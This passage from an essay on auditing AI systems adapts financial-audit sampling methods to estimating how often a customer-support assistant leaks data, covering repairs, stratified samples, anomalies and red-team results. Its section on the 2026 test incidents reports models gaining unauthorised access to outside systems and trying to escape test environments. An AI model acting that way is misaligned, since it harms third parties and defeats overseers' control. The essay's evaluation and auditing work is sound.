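| Once in 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| Once in 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| Once in 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| Once in 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| Once in 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| Once in 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| Once in 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| Once in 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

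The two rarest groups of faults account for about 62% of the fixes but only 2.9% of the failures, while the two most common account for 1.4% of the fixes and almost 54% of the failures. IBM could find the rare faults because so many people used its products. With 10,000 users, a fault that each user would encounter once in 5,000 years occurs about twice a year.

Cobb and Mills calculate from these figures that fixing a fault found by testing on expected use improves reliability 21 times as much as fixing one found by covering every path through the program. (Recalculating from their table gives a factor closer to 30.) They were promoting a development method based on testing on expected use, and they assume that the rival method is as likely to find a rare fault as a common one. A search aimed at common faults would do better. Still, the number of faults a team has removed is a poor guide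 to the failure rate.

None of these comparisons accounts for how bad each failure is. Suppose the common fault in the first table causes clumsy answers that cost $1 each to fix, while the rare ones cause breaches that cost $100,000 each. The average cost per use is then a tenth of a cent for clumsy answers and a dollar for breaches. Removing 90 of the rare faults would cut the expected harm by about 90%, while removing the common one would hardly change it. Frankl and colleagues suggest applying their analysis separately to each level of severity, which seems essential for an auditor concerned with tail risk.

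A repair can also matter more against attackers than in ordinary use. The expert's prompt might cause only one disclosure a month in ordinary use, so blocking it would barely affect the ordinary failure rate. But the block would stop people who know the prompt from using it repeatedly, unless they could get around it by rewording the prompt.

### When a repair does too little or too much

To keep the mathematics manageable, Frankl and colleagues assume in their model that every repair removes the whole fault and adds no new ones. They point out that real repairs may be partial. For instance, a programmer who sees a failure in one group of inputs may fix it only for that group, although inputs in other groups trigger it too.

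A repair can also make a program worse. Cobb and Mills write that Adams traced most of the failures he studied to earlier attempts to fix something else. They are critics of debugging reporting his finding second-hand, so "most" deserves some caution. They also describe how this can happen. A programmer changes one part until it works by itself, and the change causes a failure when that part runs with the others.

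Language models are probably harder to repair cleanly than ordinary software, because there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. The company can change the assistant's instructions, add a filter or retrain the model. A filter that recognises the expert's exact prompt would stop that prompt but perhaps no others. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer, so a refusal of one wording is weak evidence that the model will refuse another. Attackers can also adapt to a repair, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did when they broke 12 published defences.

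Retraining affects the model's answers to many inputs besides the one that failed. In some of Schwarzer and Niekum's early training runs, which weren't meant to repair a known failure, retraining ruined the replies. A company that retrains its assistant to protect customer data could have a similar problem if the assistant stops disclosing other people's data by refusing to discuss anyone's order.

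### What to test again

After a repair, the auditor should first rerun the prompt that failed. About 300 repeats without a failure would rule out an elicitation probability above 1%. The auditor should also try rewordings that the company hasn't seen, since the company may have used the original prompt to make the repair. A company can keep all its old failing prompts and run them after every update to catch failures that return. But passing these tests doesn't show that the assistant has no other failures. Hamlet and Taylor note that once developers have corrected the faults a set of tests exposed, there is no reason to think those tests have any further significance.

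The search needs repeating too, preferably by experts who know how the repair works, because real attackers may learn how it works and try to get around it. The four original campaigns, including the three that found nothing, are evidence about the old version. If the auditor measured detection power on a weakened copy of that version, the measurement also needs repeating on a weakened copy of the new one, because a repair might make the remaining weaknesses harder to find without removing them.

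The auditor needs a new random sample of ordinary use, and can't get one by rerunning the old conversations. Suppose the assistant has 10,000 faults, each of which causes a failure once in a million conversations, so the overall failure rate is 1%. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain about 30 failures. If the company fixes the faults behind all 30 and reruns the same conversations, none of them will fail. Someone who treated the rerun as a new random sample would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.1%. The true rate would be 0.997%, and a new sample of the same size would again contain about 30 failures.

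The old conversations no longer represent ordinary use because the company chose its repairs to make them pass. The auditor can draw a new sample from the same month's records, but must draw it at random after the company finishes the repair, and must not show the company the conversations beforehand. The new version then has to produce its own answers to them.

Even fresh samples can mislead if the company keeps trying until it passes. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 has about a 5% chance of containing no failures. If the company makes 14 repairs that leave this rate unchanged, and the auditor draws a fresh sample after each, there is about a 51% chance that at least one sample will contain no failures. The auditor should therefore report every sample, including those that led to another repair. It also takes less sampling to finish searching and repairing first, and then draw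 one large sample from a version that the company has agreed not to change.

Cobb and Mills use results from older versions to predict the reliability of the next one. They measure the average time between failures for each version and fit a trend. If the time gets shorter from one version to the next, the repair has made the program worse. The prediction depends on future repairs continuing the trend, and a single retraining of a language model could break that trend.

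The old upper bound on the failure rate still holds after a repair that can only remove failures, because the new rate can't be higher than the old one. A filter that replaces some answers with a fixed refusal meets this condition for disclosures, because the refusal contains no customer data. The old bound still holds for answers to the same inputs, as long as the auditor keeps counting any failures in the old sample. But it doesn't cover needless refusals, which the filter may cause, or disclosures that happen because a customer rewords a refused request.

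A search followed by repairs may make the assistant much safer than a random sample can show. Frankl and colleagues argue that when failures are too rare for operational testing to trigger, debug testing is the only testing method that might reduce them further. But debug testing can't show how low the failure rate has become, and operational testing would need an infeasible number of tests to show it.

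## Testing key items in full and sampling the rest

Financial auditors have long checked the largest or riskiest entries one by one and taken a random sample of the rest, keeping the two sets of results separate until the end. An auditor of AI systems who has a list of worrying scenarios and a limited budget can do much the same.

### Three ways to select items

The international standard on audit evidence, ISA 500, gives an auditor three ways to select items: test all of them, pick specific ones, or take a sample. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issues it locally as *Auditing Standard ASA 500 Audit Evidence* (2015).

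Testing every item suits a small population. *Audit Sampling* (Ang, 2013), an article for accountants in Singapore, gives the example of a company with three employees, where the auditor can check every contract and meet every employee. In a larger population, the auditor may select key items to test, such as very large or unusual transactions, which makes finding errors more likely and can cover much of the total value.

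A sample is instead meant to support a conclusion about the whole population. The British regulator's version of the sampling standard, FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated May 2022)* (2022), therefore requires that every item have a chance of selection. The sample counts as statistical only if the auditor also selects items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results.

Results from key items can't be projected to the rest. Ang describes an auditor who checks every sale above S$10,000. These checks provide no evidence about the smaller sales. Large sales may need a manager's approval that small ones don't, or a dishonest clerk may keep false sales just under the limit. The error rate could therefore be higher or lower among small sales than among large ones, and the auditor has to test some small sales to find out.

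### A ledger example

Suppose a company's sales ledger lists 5,000 invoices worth $10 million in total. An auditor checks all 100 invoices above $20,000 and a random sample of 200 from the other 4,900.

| | Invoices over $20,000 | All other invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the ledger | 100 | 4,900 |
| Recorded value | $7,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Number checked | 100 | 200 (worth $120,000) |
| Overstatement found | $70,000 | $600 |
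| Estimated overstatement | $70,000 | $15,000 |

The sampled invoices were overstated by $600 in $120,000, or 0.5%. Projecting this to $3 million gives $15,000, so the best estimate for the whole ledger is $85,000. If the auditor had combined the two groups, they would have found $70,600 of errors in $7.12 million and projected about $99,000. That figure is too high because it comes from treating small invoices as about as error-prone as large ones. Under the FRC's standard, auditors should project each group separately and then add the results.

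The $70,000 is exact, unless the auditor made a mistake, and the company can correct it because the auditor knows which invoices are wrong. The company can't correct most of the $15,000, because the auditor has found only $600 of it.

### High-risk scenarios and all other use

For the support assistant, the key items are the scenarios where a disclosure seems most likely. The auditor might list conversations about orders that two customers share, requests from people who say they are acting for a relative, and messages containing pasted instructions for the assistant. Some of these scenarios would come from the company's past incidents and others from the search campaigns. If the expert's prompt worked by claiming to speak for another customer, the auditor would add that scenario to the list.

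The expert's exact prompt is also a key item, so its 30 disclosures in 100 repeats can't be projected to other conversations.

To estimate a failure rate, the auditor turns the list of scenarios into a rule that puts every conversation in one of two groups, called strata. One stratum contains the high-risk conversations. The other is the residual population, which is all other use. The auditor then draws conversations at random from each stratum, has the assistant answer them again, and calculates

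failure rate = Σ *W* × *p*, summed over the strata,

where *W* is a stratum's share of all use and *p* is the failure rate within it.

The sampled conversations must come from real use, because multiplying the stratum's share of traffic by the failure rate in conversations that red-teamers wrote would give a meaningless number.

The auditor also has to set the rule before testing. Otherwise, whenever a conversation in the residual failed, someone could argue that it had been high-risk all along and move it, and the residual would always appear to have no failures.

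### An estimate from 3,000 tests

Suppose 2% of the assistant's conversations are high-risk. The auditor has a budget of 3,000 tests and spends 1,000 of them on this stratum.

| | High-risk conversations | All other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 2% | 98% | 100% |
| Conversations a day | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tests | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Failures | 5 | 0 | 5 |
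| Estimated failures a day | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Upper bound on failures a day | 230 | 1,810 | 2,040 |

The estimated failure rate is 2% × 0.5% + 98% × 0 = 0.01%, or about 100 disclosures a day.

For the upper bound on the total to have 95% confidence, each stratum's bound needs 97.5%. The sum can be too low only if at least one of the two bounds is, and each has at most a 2.5% chance of that, so the sum has at most a 5% chance. The high-risk failure rate could be as high as 1.16%, which would mean about 230 disclosures a day. The residual rate could be as high as 0.18%, which would mean about 1,800 a day because the residual contains almost all the traffic.

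So the auditor's best estimate is 100 disclosures a day, but the auditor can't rule out 2,000. About 89% of that upper bound comes from the residual stratum, where the sample contained no failures. If one of the 2,000 conversations sampled there had failed, the estimate would have risen from 100 to 590 a day and the bound to nearly 3,000.

A plain random sample of 3,000 conversations would have included only about 60 high-risk ones. If the true rate is 100 disclosures a day, such a sample has a 74% chance of containing no disclosures, which would give an upper bound of about 1,000 a day, half the stratified test's bound. But the stratified test found five failures that the company can study. It also supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that high-risk conversations alone cause at least about 39 disclosures a day, which a sample with no disclosures couldn't support.

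### Where to spend the next tests

Suppose the auditor can run another 1,000 tests. Running them on high-risk conversations lowers the joint bound only from 2,040 to about 1,990 disclosures a day, if the same share fail as before. Running them on the residual lowers it to about 1,440, if none fail. An extra test in the residual therefore lowers the bound about 12 times as much as one in the high-risk group.

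But testing the residual is a poor way to find failures to repair. At the rates seen so far, another 1,000 high-risk tests would find about five more failures, while another 1,000 residual tests would probably find none. Auditors should test the high-risk stratum to help the company improve the assistant, and the residual to give outsiders a lower bound on the total.

There is also a standard answer for an auditor who wants the most precise estimate of the total. If every test costs the same, the number of tests in each stratum should be proportional to

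*W* × √[*p*(1 − *p*)].

With a high-risk failure rate of 0.5%, the best split of 3,000 tests depends on how often the residual fails.

| Failure rate in the residual | Best number of high-risk tests | Best number of residual tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 380 | 2,620 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 940 | 2,060 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,770 | 1,230 |

The auditor's split was about right if the residual fails once in 100,000 conversations, but nobody knows whether it does. An auditor who is confident that the residual is safe will test it less, and so will have little evidence about whether that confidence is justified. It seems wise to set a minimum number of residual tests based on the bound the auditor needs. For example, to show with the same 97.5% confidence that the residual causes at most 100 disclosures a day, the auditor would need to test about 36,000 conversations from it without finding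 a disclosure.

The auditor can also lower the bound without running more tests by dividing the 5% chance of error unequally between the two strata, as long as the auditor chooses the split in advance. Allowing 0.5% for the high-risk stratum and 4.5% for the residual would have given a joint bound of about 1,800 instead of 2,040.

Bounding many strata separately can make the overall bound much higher. Suppose the auditor divides the residual into ten equal topics, runs 200 tests on each, and finds no failures. If the auditor bounds each topic separately and adds the results, the residual's bound rises from about 1,800 disclosures a day to 29,000. This happens because each topic has few tests and needs a higher confidence level, and because the sum assumes that every topic's failure rate is at its upper bound at once. If the auditor sampled the topics in proportion to their traffic, they should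 instead pool the results and compute one bound from all 2,000 tests.

### How an AI system differs from a ledger

In the ledger, checking 2% of the invoices covered 70% of the value. The FRC's standard gives a similar example, in which 20% of the items make up 90% of an account balance. Auditors start with large items because a large invoice can be overstated by more than a small one. After checking the large invoices, and before sampling any others, the auditor knew that the rest couldn't be overstated by more than their total recorded value of $3 million.

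An AI conversation has no recorded value that limits the harm it can do. The high-risk stratum contained 2% of the conversations and, as far as the auditor knew, may have contained only 2% of the possible disclosures. An ordinary question about a late parcel could expose one customer's address or a thousand. The auditor therefore can't use tests of the high-risk conversations to put an upper limit on the harm from the rest.

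The FRC's standard also describes value-weighted selection, in which the auditor draws individual units of money at random and checks the invoices that contain them, so a $500 invoice is 500 times as likely to be checked as a $1 invoice. The auditor can sometimes use another quantity in place of recorded value. If the assistant opens two million customer records a day, for example, the auditor could draw 3,000 of these openings at random, and a conversation that opened 500 records would be 500 times as likely to be selected as one that opened a single record. If none of the 3,000 records reached the wrong person, the upper bound would be about 2,000 exposed records a day. This works only if the company logs a quantity that puts an upper limit on the possible harm, and most kinds of AI failure have no such measure.

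A ledger is also finite, and its entries don't change while the auditor reads them. But an assistant that handles a conversation safely once may disclose data the next time, so "testing a scenario in full" has no exact meaning for a language model. Running each of 200 prompts 300 times would require 60,000 answers, and customers would still phrase the same requests in other ways.

A ledger can omit transactions, so the FRC's standard requires evidence that the population is complete before the auditor samples from it. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US regulator, the PCAOB, notes that asking customers to confirm their recorded debts to a company can't be relied on to reveal unrecorded ones. Likewise, an AI auditor who samples last month's records learns nothing about conversations that the company didn't log.

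The assistant's 2% share of high-risk conversations is also an estimate, unlike the ledger's $3 million total for small invoices, which came from simple addition. If the auditor sorted 10,000 random conversations by hand and found 200 high-risk ones, the true share could plausibly be from 1.7% to 2.3%, which would put the estimate between about 87 and 115 disclosures a day. That error is small compared with the uncertainty about the failure rates. A change in how people use the assistant matters more, since the estimate would triple to 300 if the high-risk share grew to 6% next month.

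An imperfect sorting rule doesn't invalidate the upper bound, but it can make the estimate too low. Suppose the rule misses half of the conversations that fit the listed scenarios, leaving another 2% of traffic, with the same 0.5% failure rate, in the residual. The true total is then 200 disclosures a day. The upper bound accounts for the misplaced conversations because the auditor sampled from the entire residual, including them. But there is about an 80% chance that none of the 2,000 residual tests fails, in which case the auditor will probably report an estimate near 100, half the true number. This is another reason to report the upper bound next to the estimate.

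### Testing every conversation with software

Having a second AI model judge every conversation removes sampling risk, but the model can still miss failures. The PCAOB similarly warns accountants that they can apply a procedure to every transaction in a ledger and still miss a misstatement.

Suppose the assistant discloses data 100 times a day, and a judge reads all million conversations, catches 60% of the disclosures and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations. The judge would flag about 1,060 conversations. People could reread these in about 18 hours and confirm 60 disclosures, far more than the five that the 3,000 tests found.

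The judge would also pass about 999,000 conversations, including 40 with disclosures. To estimate how many it missed, the auditor has to read a random sample of the passed conversations. If a sample of 3,000 is clean, the judge could still have missed up to about 1,000 disclosures that day. Ruling out more than 100 would take a clean sample of about 30,000, or 500 hours of reading. The flagged conversations are in effect key items that people check in full, and the passed ones are the residual. Software can greatly improve the list of key items, but the auditor still has to sample the rest.

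### The 2026 exposure drafts

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards for financial auditors, is revising three of them: ISA 330 on responding to risks, ISA 500 on evidence and ISA 520 on analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's payroll with last year's. It published exposure drafts, which are proposals for public comment, in August 2026. According to IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the board approved the drafts unanimously in June and will take comments until 15 December 2026.

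The drafts seem to leave the three ways of selecting items unchanged. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) lists no change to them in its summary of the main changes, and no special rule for testing whole populations with software. Instead, the draft of ISA 500 has a new appendix on using "technological tools" to obtain evidence. IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) says the board took this approach because standards based on principles will stay relevant longer than standards written for a specific technology.

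Other proposals would still affect an auditor who tests a whole ledger with software. Auditors would have to evaluate whether the information they use is relevant and reliable, whereas under the current standard they only have to consider it. The attributes of reliability include accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility, so an auditor who ran a program over every invoice would need grounds for trusting its input data. The draft definition of substantive procedures, which are tests meant to detect material misstatements, would also leave room for new techniques.

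The draft would remove the requirement in ISA 330 that auditors carry out substantive procedures on every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, however low they judge the risk. Of the draft's changes, this one matters most for the residual. The board would rely instead on the more rigorous risk assessment that another standard already requires, and on a new step in which auditors stand back and evaluate whether their evidence is sufficient.

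That may be reasonable for accounts, where auditors have long experience of where errors occur, but an AI auditor would be unwise to copy it. In the support assistant example, copying it would mean skipping the 2,000 residual tests because ordinary conversations seem safe. The estimate would still be 100 disclosures a day, but the auditor would have no evidence about 98% of the traffic.

The current standards should stay in force until around the middle of 2029. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final versions of the revised standards, and the board proposes that they take effect at least 18 months after approval. The revised standards will govern audits of financial statements, not of AI systems. In June 2026 the board also discussed adding "AI and cybersecurity assurance" to the list of technology topics it monitors.

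## Projecting a failure to the whole or setting it aside as an anomaly

Suppose one of the 3,000 random conversations with the support assistant had contained a disclosure. The company investigates and tells the auditor it was an anomaly. If the auditor agrees, the sample can be treated as clean. Otherwise, the one disclosure represents hundreds of others a day in conversations nobody read. Financial auditors face this choice whenever they find an error in a sample, and their standards rarely allow them to treat the error as an anomaly.

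### What the sampling standard requires

FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025), a later edition of the British sampling standard, requires the auditor to investigate the nature and cause of every error in a sample. The auditor must then project the errors to the population, as in the ledger example. AUASB's Australian version words these requirements identically.

The exception is an anomaly, an error that is "demonstrably not representative" of errors in the population. The auditor may leave an anomaly out of the projection, but the FRC expects this only in "extremely rare circumstances". The auditor must use additional procedures to establish with a high degree of certainty that the error doesn't affect the rest of the population, and can't rely on a plausible explanation from the company.

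An anomaly still counts towards the total error. In the ledger, the sampled small invoices contained $600 of overstatement, which projected to $15,000. Suppose $500 of this came from one invoice that the auditor proves to be an anomaly. The other $100 projects to $2,500. Unless the company corrects the $500, the auditor adds it to the projection, giving a best estimate of $3,000.

The auditor compares the estimate with the tolerable misstatement, a limit set when planning the sample. If the limit was $10,000, the test passes only because the auditor called the error an anomaly. Without that label, the sample would give no reasonable basis for a conclusion, and the auditor could test more invoices or ask the company to investigate further.

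The standard also requires the auditor to count a selected item as an error if its documents are missing and no alternative check is suitable. An AI auditor could apply the same rule to sampled conversations with missing records, since a company could otherwise improve its results by losing the records.

### One failure in 3,000

A failure rate is easier to project than a sum of money, because the share of failures in the sample is already the estimate for the population. One failure in 3,000 means about 333 disclosures a day. The upper bound is the rate at which only 5% of samples would contain at most one failure:

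(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

The first term is the chance of no failures and the second is the chance of exactly one. For 3,000 conversations, *p* is 0.158%, or about 1,580 disclosures a day. If the auditor calls the failure an anomaly, the upper bound falls to about 1,000 a day and the projected rate falls to zero.

Adding the anomaly back changes the total little here, because the projection gives about 10,000 disclosures over 30 days and the anomaly adds one. The anomaly matters more if it was severe. A single conversation that exposed 50,000 customers' records could outweigh a month of ordinary disclosures, even if it never happened again. The company also can't undo the exposure the way it could correct an invoice.

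The auditor can't claim 95% confidence in the bound of 1,000 if they would have set aside any single failure. At a true rate of 1,000 disclosures a day, a sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance of containing no failures and a 15% chance of containing exactly one. An auditor who always sets aside a single failure would therefore wrongly clear the assistant about 20% of the time.

Finding a failure in a random sample is also strong evidence that there are others, so we should expect few anomalies. If a failure happened only once in a month's 30 million conversations, a random sample of 3,000 would have one chance in 10,000 of including it. If the assistant failed once in every 3,000 conversations on average, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one failure.

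Almost any rare failure looks like an anomaly when someone examines it alone. It is easy to miss that a sampled failure represents others, because the others may have different causes. Suppose the assistant has 10,000 faults, each of which causes a disclosure about once a month. Together they cause about 333 disclosures a day, and a sample of 3,000 conversations will contain one on average. The company could trace that disclosure to its fault and prove that the fault almost never causes one. The projection of 333 a day would still be right, because the sampled failure also represents failures from the other 9,999 faults.

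### How wide is a failure found by search?

The red-team expert's prompt is a key item, so the auditor can't project its failure to ordinary use. Calling the failure an anomaly would make no sense either, since nobody claimed the prompt was representative. But the auditor still has to ask what else fails for the same reason. Under the FRC's guidance, when errors share a feature, such as a location or a period, the auditor may identify every item with that feature and extend the tests to all of them.

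In the assistant's case, the auditor could remove parts of the prompt one at a time until it stops working. Suppose the prompt works because the user claims to be acting for another customer, and most of the other wording is irrelevant. According to the company's records, 500 conversations a day include such a claim. The auditor replays 300 of these, drawn at random, and three (1%) end in a disclosure. That implies about five disclosures a day, with an upper bound of about 13.

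This figure covers only conversations that include such a claim. But an auditor who had searched the records only for the expert's exact words might have found none and concluded that the failure didn't matter to ordinary customers.

### Showing that a failure is isolated

The company might say the disclosure in the random sample happened because its customer database returned the wrong record to the assistant. The auditor can test this explanation in stages.

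The first step is to try to reproduce the failure by replaying the conversation with everything the assistant received at the time, including the wrong record. Even if the assistant never fails in 300 replays, the company can't conclude that the failure was a one-off, because that result is compatible with an elicitation probability of up to 1%, which is 30 times the rate in dispute. An assistant that discloses data at random would also rarely repeat a failure, even though it could fail in any conversation, whatever the customer types.

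If the failure recurs, the auditor varies the wording, the customer, the type of order and the earlier messages. If it still occurs after these changes, the failure extends beyond the original conversation to a wider class of conversations.

If the database fault caused the disclosure, giving the assistant the correct record should stop it, and putting a wrong record into other conversations should produce another. The auditor needs to run both tests, and if both turn out as expected, they are good evidence that the fault was the cause. The assistant may still have a problem if it should have noticed that the name on the record wasn't the customer's.

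The auditor then has to show that the cause is absent elsewhere. This is feasible for a database fault because it can leave a trace in the logs. Suppose the auditor finds from the logs that the database returned wrong records in 40 conversations, all on one afternoon. The auditor reads all 40 and finds 12 disclosures, which raises the known total from one to 12. The auditor also has to check that the logs would have recorded the fault on other days, and that the company has fixed it.

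Even then, other faults could be causing disclosures, so the auditor needs a fresh random sample, and it has to be large. If the assistant fails once in 3,000 conversations on average, another 3,000 have a 37% chance of containing no failures. The auditor needs about 9,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The table compares the options when the fresh samples are clean.

| Treatment of the failure | Estimated disclosures a day | Upper bound |
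|---|---|---|
| Projected from 3,000 conversations | 333 | 1,580 |
| Set aside as an anomaly | 0, plus the known one | 1,000 |
| Projected, with 3,000 more clean conversations | 167 | 790 |
| Projected, with 9,000 more clean conversations | 83 | 395 |

(The chance of error in the last two rows is somewhat above 5%, because the auditor extended the sample only after seeing a failure.)

An auditor who collects enough new evidence to justify calling a failure an anomaly hardly needs to set it aside. With 9,000 more clean conversations, the upper bound is well below 1,000 even with the failure included. It seems best to include the failure in the main result and also report the figure without it, along with the evidence about its cause.

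### Causes in a ledger and in a neural network

An auditor can trace each entry in a ledger to an invoice, a delivery note and the person who typed it in. If a temporary clerk entered a wrong amount, the auditor can list and check everything else that clerk entered.

The same billions of numerical weights produce all of a language model's answers, so the weights behind a failure also helped to produce the safe answers. The auditor can change the input and see whether the failure goes away. This identifies a condition for the failure, but not every other input that meets the condition, and there is no list of those inputs to check. With current methods, a cause inside the model will almost never meet the standard for an anomaly, though a cause outside it, such as a database fault, sometimes can.

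### The company's interest in the label

If a company persuades the auditor to call the failure an anomaly, the estimate falls from 333 disclosures a day to almost none, and the company may avoid an expensive repair or a delayed release. It also usually controls the logs and replay system that the auditor needs to test the company's explanation.

People can misjudge whether a failure is an anomaly without being dishonest. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use for longer than they should have been.

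A modest error rate in such judgements is enough to make most anomaly labels wrong. Suppose that one in 50 failures in random samples is a true anomaly, and that a company's investigators recognise all of these but also mislabel 10% of the other failures as anomalies. Only about 17% of the failures they label as anomalies would be true anomalies. For 95% of the labels to be right, the investigators could mislabel only about one in 900 of the other failures. An auditor should therefore repeat the tests independently, and should have the company write down beforehand which conversations its explanation predicts will fail.

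### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six affected runs, four of them involving the same organisation. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in test environments from an outside company, Irregular, gave them access. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the tests).

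Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. CTV News reports that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and compared the incident to those that other companies had already reported.

None of these runs came from a random sample of ordinary use, so an auditor can't project their results to ordinary use. But the companies' explanation resembles a claim of anomaly, and the auditor can ask what evidence the standard would require to support it. The auditor has two claims to test, one about the open connection and the other about what the models did with it.

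More than one test had the open connection. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first review had missed. All four incidents occurred in environments built by the same partner. Under the FRC's guidance on shared features, the auditor would look at every environment that partner built, including those for other clients, but an auditor with access to only one developer can't examine the other clients' environments. The partner may not be the only weak point. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta that its incident raised questions about Meta's own containment and monitoring.

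After the fourth discovery, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The scan is useful evidence of how many incidents occurred, but it doesn't give a meaningful failure rate. Seven affected runs in 481 million would be one in 69 million, but only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed even possible signs of internet access. The rate should be calculated over the much smaller number of runs in which a model had an open connection and a task that gave it a reason to use it.

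The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach outside systems but not why they carried on. Anthropic's August post mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave internet access to Claude Mythos 5, one of the models from the July disclosure. The model again took unauthorised actions, even without a misconfiguration. Anthropic concluded in the same post that the July incidents reflected both a security failure and problems with the models' alignment.

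Anthropic then replayed parts of the original runs with edited evidence. Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge this but barely changed what it did. An unambiguous statement, however, made it abandon its original route. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, continued to interact with the outside system in about 69% of unedited replays, 23% of those with a notice that access was not permitted, and none with an explicit instruction from the operator. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented some of the harm, but part of the cause lay in the models.

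Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the models' training. It read the models' written reasoning, asked them follow-up questions, replayed edited transcripts and examined their internal activations. Each method had weaknesses. For example, the models' answers depended on how the researchers phrased the questions, and one of the tools for interpreting activations can produce false explanations. In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier interpretation and acknowledged that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

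Anthropic also tested how widely the behaviour extended. In 150 simulated runs of an impossible cybersecurity task, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. Anthropic cautions that the automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so these percentages are results of an adversarial search, not rates in ordinary use. The models also generally said, correctly, that they were in a simulation. But Mythos 5 also tried to get past the boundaries of its test environment in 59% of runs on ordinary software tasks, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did.

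An auditor couldn't call the models' conduct an anomaly on this evidence, because the conduct occurred without the supposed cause, persisted when the context changed, and extended to other kinds of task. Anthropic believes the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That may well be true, but it needs support from a sample of ordinary use.

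The lack of other known incidents is weak evidence that a failure is isolated if nobody was looking for them. Casar, a US congressman, complained to Anthropic that the earliest incident then under discussion had gone unnoticed for about three months. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity itself.

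Similar incidents at several companies don't show how common such incidents are. The law firm Lowenstein argues that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, nine days apart, "do not establish an industry pattern". They came close together partly because of when people looked. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Meta and Anthropic incidents also involved the same supplier, so they aren't independent. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

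But however common or rare the incidents are, a failure can't be set aside as an anomaly if the same cause affects other cases. The misconfiguration in Anthropic's incident can't be set aside this way, because it also occurred in Meta's. OpenAI's models got out by exploiting an unknown software flaw, Anthropic's and Meta's had a connection left open by mistake, and the UK institute gave Mythos 5 a connection on purpose. Because the models reached the internet by such different routes, their willingness to act once they got there looks like the common factor.

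## Weighing a sample and a search together

The support assistant's auditor has a random sample of 3,000 conversations with no failures and a prompt that makes the assistant disclose another customer's data in 30 of 100 tries. The auditor can't convert one result into the other, but can express both as amounts of harm and add them.

### Adding up the harm

The expected harm per day has one term for ordinary use and one for attacks:

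expected harm = *N* × *p* × *s* + *A* × *q* × *t*.

In the first term, *N* is the number of ordinary uses, *p* is the failure rate and *s* is the average severity of a failure. In the second, *A* is the number of attack attempts, *q* is the probability that an attempt succeeds at the attackers' budget, and *t* is the average severity of a success. The sample gives information about *p* and the search about *q*, but neither gives the number of future attacks, *A*.

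At a million conversations a day, the clean sample is consistent with up to about 1,000 disclosures a day in ordinary use. If 100 users a day know the prompt and send it once each, they add about 30. If the prompt spreads to 10,000 users, they add about 3,000. Suppose an accidental disclosure costs $100, because most customers ignore data they didn't ask for, and a disclosure to someone who wanted the data costs $5,000.

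| Source | Disclosures a day | Cost of each | Harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, at the upper bound | 1,000 | $100 | $100,000 |
| Attacks, if 100 users know the prompt | 30 | $5,000 | $150,000 |
| Attacks, if 10,000 users know it | 3,000 | $5,000 | $15 million |

The auditor shouldn't report the first two rows as "at most 1,030 disclosures a day". The 1,000 is an upper bound with 95% confidence, while the 30 is a best estimate that depends on a guess about how many people know the prompt.

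The number of attempts and the success probability also have to use the same unit. A single message with the prompt works 30% of the time, but a user who sends it ten times has a 97% chance of at least one disclosure. Published results often leave the unit unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the success probability per response.

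### The four possible results

If neither the sample nor the search turns up a disclosure, the auditor may conclude that ordinary use causes at most about 1,000 disclosures a day, and that these searchers couldn't cause one with the effort they made. The next step is to check the tests, because a judge that overlooks disclosures would also produce these results. The auditor can hide some known disclosures among the sampled conversations, and have the experts attack a copy of the assistant with a planted weakness. If the tests detect both the hidden disclosures and the weakness, further effort should go into searching for the most severe outcomes. A severe failure that ordinary customers almost never trigger could still exist, and reading more random conversations would be a slow way to find it.

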